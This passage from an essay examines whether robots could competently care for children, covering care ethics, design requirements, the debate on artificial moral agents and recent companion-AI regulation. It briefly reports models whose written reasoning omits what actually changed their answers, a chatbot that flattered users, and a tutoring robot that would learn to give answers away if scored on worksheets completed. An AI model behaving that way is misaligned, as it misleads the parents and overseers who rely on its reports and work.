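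In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto gives a fuller account of what a carer needs, distinguishing four elements of good care. Attentiveness is noticing that someone has a need. Responsibility is taking it on oneself to make sure the need is met, which goes beyond keeping to an agreement. Competence is meeting the need well. Tronto's example of failure is a school that makes a teacher teach mathematics when he doesn't know any, since his good intentions won't help the pupils. Responsiveness is paying attention to how the person receives the care and what he says he needs, which may differ from what the carer would want in his place.

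A robot may seem attentive when it isn't. It could follow a child's gaze to a wall, for example, without understanding why the child was looking there. McClelland (2016), in *Robotic Alloparenting*, argued that robots might soon be able to help raise children, as grandparents and older siblings do. Part of his evidence was that robots could already follow a person's gaze, direct it and check that both were looking at the same thing. He was right that a carer and child need to be able to share attention, but he also said that this ability isn't sufficient.

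In 2013, Aimee van Wynsberghe published a method for designing care robots based on Tronto's four elements. A designer starts with a particular practice, such as lifting a patient, and asks how each element appears in it before and after the robot arrives. A robot that lifts the patient by itself protects the nurse from back strain but may also remove her from the bedside. If she instead wears a powered suit that makes her stronger, she still has her hands on the patient and notices if he winces.

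A designer using the same method would look closely at bathing and nappy changing. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that these routines, which engineers might see as dull and dirty work, help build the relationship between a small child and her main carer. It may therefore be better for a childcare robot to do the washing-up while Kit's father baths him than to bath Kit itself.

### What engineers have shown so far

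The three cases and the two accounts of competence and care point to six practical requirements. Engineers have met parts of each.

| Requirement | Shown by 2026 | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of child development and of this child | Language models can give sensible written advice about children | A robot that gets to know one child over months and notices when he changes |
| An objective that allows for uncertainty | Mathematical models in which a machine has reason to defer to a person | A childcare robot that works this way |
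| Limits on force | Factory robots that limit how hard they press on an adult | Safe restraint of a struggling child |
| Reasons a parent can inspect | Fluent explanations | Explanations that reliably give the real grounds for an action |
| Acceptance of correction | Machines that follow instructions and let people change their settings | A robot that learns the right lesson from each correction |
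| Handing over to a person in time | Alarms when a child crosses a boundary | A robot that recognises early enough that it is out of its depth |

Suppose a five-year-old named Kit always stops at the kerb unless he sees a dog. A babysitter who knows this takes his hand when there is a dog across the road. A robot could not learn this from general knowledge about five-year-olds, and might have to record much of Kit's life to find it out. Sharkey and Sharkey ask who would be allowed to see such recordings, and whether the child could later have them destroyed.

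Uncertainty should usually make a robot gentler. If it doesn't know what is in the matchbox, it can ask. But at the roadside, uncertainty is a reason to hold on to Kit, because letting go by mistake could kill him. So the robot needs to consider how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

Existing limits on force are little help with children. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published force and pressure limits for robots that work beside people in factories. The limit for steady force on the hand is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The pressure limits come from tests of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. These limits are meant for accidental contact with adults, not for prising a box out of a child's fingers. A maker could let the robot block Kit's way but allow it to hold him only to prevent an immediate serious injury.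 The maker could also have it report every use of force to his parents. If the robot was too weak to hold him safely, it shouldn't take him near a road.

A robot's report of its reasoning is useful only if it is accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. In these cases, the hint was mentioned 25 per cent of the time in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and 39 per cent of the time in DeepSeek R1's. Newer models may do better, but Kit's mother would still need a record of what the robot sensed and which options it compared, as well as its explanation.

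A robot must do more than obey when people correct it. Sharkey describes a proposal by Keith Miller and colleagues that a machine shouldn't count as making ethical decisions unless it can reconsider a decision afterwards and do better next time. The stair alarm that fell silent changed in response to people, but it learned the wrong thing. Kit should also be able to correct the robot on some matters. He shouldn't be able to cancel his bedtime, but if he says the robot is hurting his wrist, it should let go unless a car is coming.

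To hand over to a person in time, the robot has to allow for how long that person takes to arrive. If Kit's mother needs forty seconds to notice her phone and come downstairs, the robot must call her forty seconds before a situation becomes more than it can handle. It will therefore sometimes call her when nothing would have gone wrong.

The robot must also call the right person. Sharkey and Sharkey observe that a child may say something about her parents that a listener should not pass on to them, such as that one of them abuses her. If Kit told the robot that his father hit him, sending his father a summary of the conversation could put Kit in danger. Somebody would have to decide in advance whom the robot should tell, and it would be strange to leave that decision to the father.

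### Should anyone build them?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason about morality. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to have this ability.

Machine ethicists often say that robots that make ethical decisions are inevitable because robots will work in hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that working in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog visits frail people, and its trainer makes sure that it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. To prevent harm, they argue, engineers should make machines safe, as they do by putting guards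 on lawnmowers, and people should limit where they use them, as they do by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

This works well for a baby monitor, which resembles Corti, but less well for a babysitter. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, anyone who hands the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role. Kit's parents therefore can't put a robot in charge of him without also giving it moral decisions to make.

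Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, think that some robots should make moral decisions, though simple machines such as toasters shouldn't. They describe three situations in which safety is not enough. A robot that only avoids causing harm won't rescue someone from a river. A robot may also have to choose between the safety of two people, or safety may conflict with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In these situations, a robot may need to make the moral decision itself if a person would be too slow or unable to make it.

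The first situation is the least convincing, because an engineer could build a robot that pulls children out of water without giving it any ideas about ethics. The other two are harder to avoid in childcare. Kit may be bleeding while his baby sister is choking, and a robot designed only for safety would never let him climb a tree. A designer could settle some of these conflicts in advance with fixed priorities, but the exceptions would soon multiply, as they did with the climbing frame.

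Formosa and Ryan nevertheless accept that a young child may form an unhealthy attachment to a robot and may not realise that its emotions are a pretence. They suggest parental supervision or limits on use. They also take seriously the worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. A father who always let the robot deal with tantrums would get little practice at dealing with them himself.

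Machine ethicists disagree about how much freedom to give a robot, as the reply by Poulsen and colleagues shows. Adam Poulsen would let care robots make ethical decisions only in situations that designers have settled beforehand, mainly to fit the care to each person's values. The robot might then choose how to calm a child after a quarrel, but not whether to lock him in his room. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx, would keep people involved where there is no agreement about what is right. Ben Byford objects that people often can't react in time, and cites research suggesting that passengers in self-driving cars may not stay alert. A mother working upstairs is presumably no readier to step in. Alan Winfield, whose robot kept switching between two rescues, values the research but doubts that anyone should use such machines in the real world.

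Sharkey thinks the responsible course is to keep robots out of roles that require moral competence, including minding children. She also sees no need to discover a robot's limits by trial, since we can tell without trying it that leaving children with an unfeeling machine for long periods is a bad idea. She is right about that experiment, but some faults appear only in testing or use, as OpenAI found when its chatbot began to flatter people. Makers therefore still need to test robots in simulation and with an adult in the room.

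The two sides disagree less about childcare than their papers' titles suggest. Formosa and Ryan's best examples involve self-driving cars, which sometimes have to act before anyone can intervene. Parents can usually avoid that situation at home by staying within reach.

### From a lullaby to daily care

The competence a robot needs depends on its job. Evers and Farisco propose judging robotic childcare by its type, context and extent. The table applies these three dimensions to four jobs.

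| Job | Type of care | Context | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lullaby | Singing, which a machine can do | A parent in the next room | A few minutes |
| Homework help | Explaining and encouraging | A parent who can check the work | Half an hour a day |
| An hour alone | Whatever the hour turns out to require | Nobody else in the house | Short, but with full charge of the child |
| Daily care | Routines, comfort, discipline and company | Depends on who else is in the child's life | Most of the waking day |

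To sing Kit a lullaby, his robot needs a volume limit and a way to tell his parents if he keeps crying. It doesn't need to judge anything else. The only worry is how much of the singing it does, because his parents might gradually stop singing to him themselves.

Homework help needs more judgement, because a good tutor lets a child struggle before giving a hint. If the maker scored the robot on how many worksheets the child finished, it would learn to give the answers away. But mistakes here do harm slowly and are easy to see. Kit's mother can look at his reading book on Sunday, see that he has been guessing from the pictures, and change how the robot helps him.

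Leaving a boy alone with a robot for an hour would be a big step. Even ten minutes with nobody else in the house would require more of the robot than two hours with his father cooking in the next room, because his father could deal with anything unexpected. On its own, the robot might have to handle smoke, a stranger at the door, or a question about death. It would need to meet all six requirements, and no robot has been shown to do so. The standard would be lower for a sensible eleven-year-old whose parents would have left him by himself anyway, because the robot would only have to be better than no supervision.

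Children need things from a daily carer that they don't need from someone looking after them for an hour, such as touch and shared feeling. A robot could therefore look after a child for an hour without a mistake and still be the wrong carer for every afternoon of their childhood. Evers and Farisco become concerned as a robot moves from complementing human carers towards replacing them, especially for the youngest children.

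### What the rules cover

Governments have started to regulate artificial companions, mostly in response to chatbots. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 required companies to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. Guardians could limit the child's time and see a summary of how the child used the service. The draft also prohibited companies from aiming to replace users' social lives or make users dependent.

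In the United States, California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take steps to keep sexual material from them and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar procedure for suicide and reminders that the companion isn't human. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots in 2025, saying it might amount to a complete ban. In January 2026, the state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys that contain companion chatbots.

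The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. From August 2030, a new EU regulation on toys will require makers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. Evers and Farisco also mention that the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, called in 2024 for more research and vigilance about how social robots affect people.

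These measures deal mainly with what a machine says, how long a child uses it and whether it manipulates him. They could have prevented some of the worst conversations with talking toys. But a reminder every three hours that a companion is artificial will mean little to Kit, who is five. The rules don't set a test that a robot must pass before parents leave it in charge, or say when it may hold a child against his will. The 2014 edition of the international safety standard for personal care robots excludes robot toys, so it doesn't apply to a robot that a company sells as a toy.

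It is also unclear whether a child left with only a robot is legally alone. The law in England sets no minimum age for leaving a child home alone, but parents commit an offence if doing so puts the child at risk. If Kit's parents went out for an hour and left Kit with a robot, a court might not count it as a babysitter.
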